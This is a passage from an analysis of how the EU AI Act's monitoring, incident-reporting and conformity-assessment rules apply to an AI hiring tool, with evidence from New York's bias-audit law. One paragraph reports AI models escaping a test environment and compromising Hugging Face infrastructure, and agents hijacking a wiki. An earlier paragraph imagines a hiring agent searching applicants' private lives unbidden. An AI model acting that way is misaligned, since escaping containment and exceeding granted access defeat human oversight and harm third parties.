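The pooled figure assumes that the fall happens at the start of a five-month period. If it happens later, the wait is longer. The cumulative-sum figures are approximate, but that method is the best of the three for detecting a small, lasting change, and it needs no extra data. A sensible provider would run it alongside the monthly check, which is meant to catch sudden failures.

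The provider could also make the monthly alarm more sensitive. Set at two standard errors, it would sound at 47 or fewer selections and catch the fall in about three months, but it would also give a false alarm in 2.5% of months when nothing was wrong. A provider with 50 such customers would get about 15 false alarms a year for group B alone, and more for every other group and measure it follows. Someone has to investigate each one, and employers may stop using the tool in the meantime. After a dozen false alarms, investigators may also assume that the next one is false. False alarms make work for the provider, but applicants are the ones harmed when an alarm comes late, so it isn't obvious that the provider alone should choose the setting.

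An alarm doesn't reveal the cause, either. A new advertisement may have attracted less suitable applicants, or the employer may have fewer jobs and be selecting fewer people from every group. Comparing group B with group A helps to rule out a shortage of jobs. To test whether the applicants are less suitable, the provider needs to know how many qualified people the tool is missing, and the recruiter's random sample provides some evidence. If the tool works as it did in testing, the sample should contain about six missed qualified applicants from group B each month. If the tool started to select only 70% of qualified applicants from group B instead of 80%, that would rise to about nine. Even if the tool hadn't changed, chance would produce nine or more about one month in seven, so the provider also has to collect these counts for a while before they mean much.

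None of this works unless someone records who belongs to group B. If group B is an ethnic group, Article 4a prohibits the employer from passing those records to the provider, though the employer could probably send monthly totals that don't identify anyone.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the EU law that protects fundamental rights. Clause 9.5 of the draft gives the provider two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A reasonably plausible link between the system and the harm is enough to require a report, even without proof that the system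 caused the harm.

As the deployer, an employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that even correct use of the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use.

These deadlines suit events with a clear date, such as a crash or a power cut. A fall in group B's selection rate has no such date, and it counts as a serious incident only if it breaches someone's rights, which may take a lawyer months to establish. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 is meant to clarify the definitions. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy among its examples of an incident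 or malfunction. These examples help, but the provider still has to decide when a run of misclassified applicants has become discrimination, and it has an interest in deciding late.

### Changing, recalling and retiring the tool

Providers often update their software, so the Act distinguishes ordinary updates from substantial modifications. A change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the provider must have the system assessed again.

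Clause 9.3 of the draft lets a provider plan for changes. A provider that retrains the ranking tool every three months could document what data it will use, which tests it will run and what results it will accept. Retraining within those limits would then be planned maintenance. But small changes can add up. If each version may widen the gap between groups by two percentage points over the previous one, the gap could grow by ten points after five rounds, even though every round passed. The draft lists the cumulative impact of planned changes only among the things that the documentation "can include". A provider should compare each new version with the one that passed the original assessment.

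McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that hiring tools already in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. This spares employers a sudden burden, but it gives the provider of an old, biased tool a reason not to redesign it.

If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the provider may have to recall the tool. Clause 9.1 requires the provider to be able to identify every version and trace it to the companies that received it, so it should know whom to warn. NIST's framework covers the same problem in its Manage function. As reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), the function calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent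 with their intended use, and for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. An organisation should therefore decide before release who may switch the tool off, and practise working without it, because an employer that has dismissed half its recruiters can't easily go back to reading every application.

Switching the tool off doesn't help the people it has already rejected. The employer could rerun their applications through a corrected version and invite anyone who was wrongly overlooked, at least where the job is still open. That requires keeping the old applications after the tool is withdrawn. Privacy is a reason to delete them, but a rejected applicant who later sues may need them as evidence. The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for a deployer's logs is far shorter, so the records of how the tool treated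 applicants may be deleted years before the documentation of how it worked.

### General-purpose models and agents

A company that sells a general-purpose language model can't list its uses in advance. If the ranking tool relies on such a model, three organisations share the work:

| | What it can observe | What it can usefully check after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model and its training, but little about each customer's use | Dangerous abilities, security, faults that many customers report |
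| Provider of the ranking tool | How well the model ranks applications | Fairness and accuracy, especially after the model changes |
| Employer | The applicants, the cut-off and the recruiters | Oversight, complaints, local changes in who applies |

In a profile written at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly for developers of the largest models, Barrett and colleagues assign tasks to the organisations that have enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. They want developers to revisit their go/no-go decision at each major stage, and they list staged release among the ways to reduce risk. The principle for assigning tasks is sensible, but it doesn't settle who acts when nobody has enough information. This could happen with correlated bias and discrimination, one of the harms they list. If thirty hiring tools inherit the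 same bias from one model, neither the model provider nor any single employer would see the combined effect in its own data.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Under the same article, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then give that company documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk. A model company can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, even if its customers go on to build hiring tools.

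The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, under which a signatory makes different people within the company responsible for overseeing risk management, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Commitment 9 requires signatories to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout the model's lifecycle, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Both commitments concern "systemic" risks such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, while unfair hiring is left mostly to companies further down the supply chain.

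AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are harder to monitor. An employer's agent might rank applications, email the applicants and book interviews. It might also search the web for details of their private lives, without anyone having planned it. A monthly count of selections wouldn't reveal that search. Organisations can't list everything an agent will do, but they can limit which tools it may use, decide which actions need approval, and log the rest. Barrett and colleagues left the subject of agents for future versions of their profile.

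Recent incidents have tested the reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that AI agents had hijacked. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to two gaps in the rules. First, the Code gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, but sets no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves without demonstrable harm. Second, the Act's duties for these models begin when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible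 for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

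### Which values get attention in use

The rules that apply after release work best for physical safety and security. An injury or a break-in is usually visible, somebody has a reason to report it, and the reporting deadline is clear. The rules work only partly for privacy. The GDPR has long required organisations to report data breaches, but nothing alerts anyone when the tool infers something private from a CV.

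These checks work worst for fairness, because a single rejection looks the same whether or not it was discriminatory. Finding discrimination usually takes group data that the employer may not have, months of records and someone willing to compare them. The Digital Omnibus helps somewhat by strengthening the position of public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could use this power to get any monitoring results the provider has.

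Recent accounts suggest that many deployers don't expect to do this work. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, a consultant who prepares companies for the Act reports repeatedly finding the same gaps in their evidence. One common belief is that these duties are "the vendor's job". The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries before November 2025. Riehle (2026), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that the study covered employment, education, policing, migration and public benefits. Interviews and consulting work can show how organisations think about their duties, but not what share compare groups once a system is running.

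Incident reports won't provide that figure either, because an employer that never compares how its hiring tool treats different groups will rarely find discrimination to report. A year without reports could mean that hiring tools are fair or that employers haven't checked them for discrimination.

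## How conformity is assessed and by whom

An employer that buys a ranking tool can rarely check it in depth, so it relies on someone else's finding that the tool meets the requirements. The value of that finding depends on who made it and what they examined. For example, the provider may have tested its own product, or an outside auditor may have spent three days reviewing the provider's procedures without running the tool.

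### Who assesses, and what they examine

Standards bodies distinguish three kinds of conformity assessment by the assessor's relationship to the product:

- **First-party:** the provider assesses its own tool, as it did with the 1,000 past applications.
- **Second-party:** a customer, or someone else with an interest in using the tool, assesses it. An employer might run the tool on its own old applications before buying it.
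- **Third-party:** the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the tool.

An employer has good reason to test the tool carefully, since it hires from the shortlist. But its interests differ from the applicants'. If the tool finds ten good candidates for one job, the employer may not care that it missed two others.

Assessments also differ in what they examine. An assessor may examine an organisation's management system or a particular AI system. The assessment may also be of a person, such as an auditor who takes an exam, or of a body, such as a certification company that has to show its auditors are competent.

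A certificate for a management system is weak evidence about any one product. Suppose the provider's procedures require a fairness test for every product, a report to a named manager, and a written decision. If the ranking tool scores an impact ratio of 0.60, and the manager accepts that score and records the reasons, an auditor of the management system would find that everyone had followed the procedure. And if the provider sells 20 products and the auditor checks the records of four chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that the auditor won't see the ranking tool's records at all.

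In the medical device industry, TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an organisation that an EU country designates to assess products), spent years assessing the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act on evidence of a problem.

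A management system is still worth assessing because a test of the ranking tool covers only one version, and a good result may not hold after the next update. Procedures for retesting reduce that risk, so an employer should want evidence of these procedures as well as a good test result.

### The EU procedure, step by step

Under the AI Act, the provider of the ranking tool has to do the following before it sells the tool:

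1. **Classify it.** Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and recruitment is one of them. A system on the list can escape the high-risk duties if it does only something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. It can't escape if it profiles people, and ranking applicants by how suitable they look is profiling.
2. **Write the technical documentation.** This covers the tool's purpose, design, data, tests, risk management and monitoring plan.
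3. **Assess conformity.** For a hiring tool, the provider uses the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows a tool that meets the high-risk requirements, and that its development and monitoring match the documentation.
4. **Sign the EU declaration of conformity.** The provider thereby takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance.
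5. **Apply the CE marking,** the same mark that appears on toys and kettles. Software can carry it in digital form.
6. **Register the tool** in an EU database. The public can look up most entries, including the declaration and the instructions for use.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool in any of these steps. The CE marking means that the provider has concluded that the tool complies, but a buyer could easily mistake the marking for official approval.

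Registration at least gives outsiders some information. The database includes the tool's instructions, which must state its accuracy, so a rejected applicant who knew the tool's name could look up that figure. Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, so the database would show that a town council uses such a tool to rank applicants, but not that a supermarket chain does.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the first step harder for outsiders to check. A provider that uses one of the exceptions must still register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. But the register no longer has to include a summary of that reasoning. A company that wrongly described its ranking tool as a "narrow procedural task" would have to name the exception publicly, but would not have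 to explain publicly why it applied.

The amendments also reduce paperwork for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can use a simplified technical documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

### Which systems need a notified body

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the European standards written at the Commission's request to support the Act. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so for now a provider of a biometric system would have to use a notified body.

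Under Annex VII, which Springlex's *Annex 7* reproduces unofficially, the notified body first decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. It can see the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's evidence is inadequate, and get access to the model itself as a last resort. This is much more outside scrutiny than a hiring tool gets.

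The provider must also declare in writing that it hasn't applied to another notified body. Without this rule, a provider could apply to several bodies and keep the best answer. If each body wrongly passed a bad system one time in five, a provider that applied to five would get at least one pass about 67% of the time. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to try them one after another.

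A provider of a hiring tool apparently cannot get a notified-body assessment, even voluntarily. The European Union uses a list of codes to define what each notified body may assess, and the only codes for Annex III uses cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The provider could pay a private auditor, but the result would have no special status under the Act. The Commission has the power to extend the notified-body procedure to other Annex III uses, including hiring.

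AI in products such as medical devices is assessed using the procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already assess such products may assess the AI too, under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery, such as warehouse robots, has moved out of this group and will come under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028.

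Which authority supervises a system after its release can depend on who built the underlying model. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the tool. When a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment but must entrust the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

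### What following EN 18286 proves

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to show that it satisfies those requirements.

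So far this applies to one AI Act standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The presumption dates from 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith about the draft, explains that "quality" means compliance with the whole Act. That makes the standard broad, but a procedure for managing data doesn't guarantee that the data is suitable. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its procedures under Article 17, but not for the ranking tool's training data under Article 10 or the tool's accuracy under Article 15.

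Publicity for the standard can overstate its legal effect. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), the British standards body's announcement of 23 July, promised a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but the EU had not cited the standard at that point, so following it gave no such presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* is more careful, describing a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially" with Article 17.

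In October 2026 the other standards were still in development, the European Parliament reports. The missing ones cover:

- risk management (Article 9)
- data governance, including bias (Article 10)
- logging (Article 12)
- information for deployers (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

The missing standards are for the articles about the system itself. Without them, a company that sells face recognition can't apply the full set, so it must have a notified body assess its system. The provider of the ranking tool may assess itself with or without standards, so it just has less guidance on what to check. If the standards remain delayed, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications.

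The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the voluntary Code of Practice instead, but following the Code doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

### The new dates, and the argument over the delay

The late standards are the main reason the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July. (The Parliament's own timeline says that the two adopted it on 29 May, which doesn't match the Official Journal.)

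| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The arguments for delay are largely practical. Without standards, every provider must interpret the Act's general wording itself, and two careful companies could spend a lot of money only to reach different interpretations. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise providers. According to the amending regulation's preamble, keeping the old date would have raised costs significantly without good reason.

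Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has gained time without fixing the law. People who want stronger protection can instead object that the delay burdens applicants, who did nothing to cause it.

The second objection is strengthened by the fact that the exemption for older systems also covers copies sold later. The European Union confirmed that a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can go on selling the same design afterwards without certification. The duties may therefore never apply to a ranking tool that first goes on sale in March 2027, rather than applying 16 months late. Suppose the tool ranks 20,000 applications a month, 46% of them from qualified people, and misses 20% of the qualified applicants when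 compliance would have cut that to 10%. It would miss an extra 920 qualified people a month for as long as the provider leaves the design unchanged. Among exempt systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030.

The delay seems defensible as a way to finish the standards, but the case for letting tools sold in the meantime keep the exemption indefinitely seems weaker.

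The standards may still be late. The Commission had proposed starting the duties soon after the standards and other support were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will start whether or not the standards exist. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of public comment to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited around May 2027, and the standard on bias, which opened for comment only in October, in about September or October. That would leave hiring companies two or three months to apply the bias standard. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

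### Certificates and tests outside the Act

Companies can also use several voluntary schemes. None of them gives a presumption of conformity, but a provider can include the evidence they produce in its technical documentation, and an employer can ask for it in a contract.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Assessor | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | A certification company | The organisation has the required policies and procedures and, as far as the auditor saw, follows them |
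| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification company | Usually a national accreditation body | The company is competent to audit AI management systems |
| AI Verify | One AI system and the records of how a company built it | Usually the company itself | No overall pass; the company gets a report of results |
| Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue | One AI application | The developer or an outside assessor | The evidence shows that the remaining risks are acceptable |
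| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product or, in a separate programme, one professional | An assessor authorised by IEEE, or an examiner | The product meets the ethics criteria that apply to it, or the person knows how to use them |

ISO and IEC write the management standard but don't certify anyone. In a typical certification, an auditor reads the organisation's documents, then visits or interviews staff to see whether practice matches the documents. Shorter checks follow each year, and after three years the organisation has to renew the certificate.

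ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the companies that sell these certificates, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. These requirements matter because someone who has spent a career auditing information security may not notice that a fairness test used biased labels. But the standard also lengthens the chain of checks, in which an accreditation body checks the certification company, the company checks the provider's procedures, and those procedures are supposed to ensure that someone checks the tool.

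An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace EN 18286, and one likely reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible. adamleonsmith explains that a harmonised standard can't let a provider make arbitrary choices, such as picking which controls to apply from a list. But the draft of EN 18286 included a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can reuse some of its work.

AI Verify, from Singapore's government, comes closer to testing the product itself. Besides its checks on process, it includes free software that tests a model's fairness, explainability and robustness. But the user supplies the test data and chooses the fairness measure. For the ranking tool, the choice of measure alone determines whether the report shows a gap between the groups. Singapore doesn't present the results as a guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. It has also tried pairing companies that use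 generative AI with specialist outside testers.

The catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first rates how much protection people need on each one. For the ranking tool, the need would be high on fairness and probably low on physical safety, so the assessor could spend more time on fairness. For each serious risk, the developer then sets measurable criteria, describes what it has done, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The last step is to examine conflicts between dimensions, such as when testing for bias requires collecting ethnic data. Few other schemes do this explicitly. The weakness is again that the developer proposes the criteria, so a pass depends a good deal on how hard the assessor challenges them.

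IEEE CertifAIEd has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor works out which criteria apply to a product and collects the evidence, and IEEE decides whether to award its mark. An employer should check whether a provider's certificate covers its product or its staff, because "Our team is CertifAIEd" might mean only that some staff have passed a course.

### A third-party method tried on two systems

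Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to combine an assessment of the organisation's process with an assessment of the system. They borrow the word "assurance" from accounting. An audit, as they use the term, mostly looks for faults in results after deployment. Assurance also covers how people produced the results, and can begin before anyone has built anything. Their method works like this:

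1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the affected community.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage, from the original reason for the project to monitoring, and collects the data, code, models and documents.
3. For each topic within a stage, the assessor grades the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.
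4. The assessor writes a report with recommendations and an overall rating.

Separate grades for process and outcome are useful because a provider can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a provider could earn the top grade for process by consulting recruiters thoroughly about how the ranking tool would fit into their work, but get the lowest grade for outcome if the recruiters' old method still worked better.

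There are four overall ratings. The best means the assessor had adequate access and found compliance with best practice. The lowest means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. This is a good feature, because a company that withholds its data gets the lowest rating instead of no rating.

The researchers tried the method on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. They found problems that testing the model alone would have missed. The firm had started its project largely because leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, without much evidence that it was feasible. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool was never deployed. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people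 later on but had no way to find out. The agency had also lost knowledge through staff turnover, as three successive teams had worked on the tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, an assessment is probably most valuable at the very start.

The trials provide better evidence for the interviews than for the rest of the method. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they hardly tested the grading of outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one end-user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions. Six outside experts found the method sound and mostly expected it to be usable, but they had only seen a ten-minute presentation and hadn't used the method themselves. Nobody has yet shown that systems improve after such an assessment. Part of the funding came through a centre sponsored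 by PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance.

### Recognition across borders

Within the EU, one assessment is enough for every member country. A provider in Singapore or the United States can also assess its own hiring tool through internal control, although it has to appoint a representative in the EU. Internal control doesn't require a certificate, so no foreign certificate has to be recognised. Recognition matters for biometric systems and regulated products, which can require assessment by a notified body. A body outside the EU can act as a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country.

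A standard can be used in another country without having the same legal effect there. BSI sells EN 18286 as a British standard, and a British company can use it to prepare for the EU market. But the presumption of conformity comes from the standard's citation in the Official Journal and applies to EU law.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are the most widely accepted across borders because accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's work. However, they assess the organisation, so they provide the least information about the ranking tool.

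A further difficulty with recognising test results from another country is that a fairness result for one population may not hold for another. A provider in Singapore might find that its tool treats Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants equally well. Even if a Spanish authority trusted the laboratory completely, the result would barely help it judge how the tool treats Roma or Moroccan applicants in Spain. Countries can agree on how to run a fairness test, but someone still has to repeat it on the people who will apply.

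### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

The provider knows its tool best, including which data sources were messy and which tests the tool nearly failed, and it can check a new version the same afternoon. An outsider has to learn all this first and charges for the time. A car company lawyer whom Kim and colleagues interviewed couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for an outside assessment, partly because internal teams understand the business and the system better.

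There might also be too few assessors. Suppose the EU market has 1,000 hiring tools and a proper assessment takes one person 40 working days. Assessing each tool once a year would occupy about 180 people full time. If providers retrained their tools every quarter and needed a new assessment each time, the work would require more than 700 people. A long queue could delay all updates, including corrections to biased tools.

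But knowledge helps applicants only if the provider has a reason to use it. A provider that assesses itself loses a sale if it fails its own product, and may lose nothing if it passes a bad one. Its incentive to test properly depends largely on how likely it is to get caught. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties as a provider is 3% of turnover, or €300,000. If authorities investigate 2% of hiring tools a year, and always find the breach and impose the maximum, the expected fine is €6,000 a year. A sound fairness test needs 820 labelled applications from group B. Having two recruiters each label all of them, at five minutes per application and €50 an hour, would cost about €6,800. Lawsuits and bad publicity add to the risk of skipping the test, and many companies would run it anyway. Still, self-assessment with so little inspection relies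 heavily on providers' goodwill.

Outside assessors have their own conflict of interest, because the company they assess usually pays them and can choose someone more lenient next time. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from selling consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The authority that designated them can withdraw the designation. Private auditors may have no such restrictions, so a firm that helped write a provider's fairness procedures could later certify them.

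Assessors may also lack access to the evidence they need. A notified body has a legal right to the data it needs, but a private auditor sees only what its contract allows. An auditor who gets only a summary of test results can check the arithmetic but not whether the labels were fair or how many earlier versions failed. Independence helps little without this access, and an internal team that has it may find more faults. Published audits should therefore state what information the auditor asked for but didn't get.

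It seems wrong to leave the whole assessment of hiring tools to the provider, because the harm is so hard for applicants to see. New York City already requires an independent bias audit for some of these tools. A public laboratory could check them without repeating the full assessment. It could keep a set of labelled applications that no provider has seen, run each tool on it and publish the errors for each group. This would cost far less than a full assessment, wouldn't require access to the model, and would prevent a provider from choosing the test that suits it. The laboratory would have to limit the number of attempts and replace applications as providers learned what was in the set. It would also need its own legal basis for holding data on ethnic origin or disability, because Article 4a doesn't let a provider or an employer hand over their data.

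## What the evidence says about whether the checks work

New York City's law on bias audits took effect in July 2023, so researchers have had time to see what employers did about it. A check like this can fail in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- **Do organisations carry out the checks?** Several studies and government audits cover this, mostly in New York and the Netherlands.
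- **Do different assessors reach the same result?** A few small studies bear on this, but none of them had several auditors assess the same deployed system under a law.
- **Do systems change as a result?** The evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm is the best documented.
- **Are fewer people harmed?** Direct evidence is very scarce.

### Who published an audit in New York

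Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year they must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the ranking tool's ratio of 0.60 and keep using it. But publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer under federal discrimination law.

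For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about shops or restaurants.

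The missing audits don't prove that 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have kept a finished audit private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

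The law's biggest loophole is its definition of a tool. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of a ranking tool by saying that it gives the recruiter's opinion equal weight, even though another employer that gives the same tool's ranking the most weight would need one. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

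Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below the rule's threshold of 0.80. We would expect this if employers mostly publish good results, but it doesn't prove that they do.

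### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have been spread across as many as nine reports.

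The audits also have large gaps in their data. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 100 more people apply through the ranking tool without stating their group. If they all belong to group B and the tool selects none of them, group B's selection rate falls from 30% to 60 ÷ 300 = 20%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If the tool selects all 100, the rate rises to 160 ÷ 300 = 53%, and the ratio rises to 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.80.

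Some audits don't describe the employer's hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will look fair on average whatever the real tool does. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include little or no data about their own applicants.

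### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. (Their firm sells these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.)

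The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so the department was checking employers that had at least partly complied and not those that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. So enforcement still depends mainly on complaints from applicants, who often don't know that a tool ranked them.

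### Would another assessor agree?

The Comptroller's review also happened to test whether the two public bodies would agree, and their results were very different. Local Law 144 leaves a lot of room for such differences. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also calculate the impact ratio differently. By definition, no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits.

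More controlled studies suggest that agreement depends on what people are judging. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 60% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. They tended to disagree when a document described a safeguard that they couldn't inspect.

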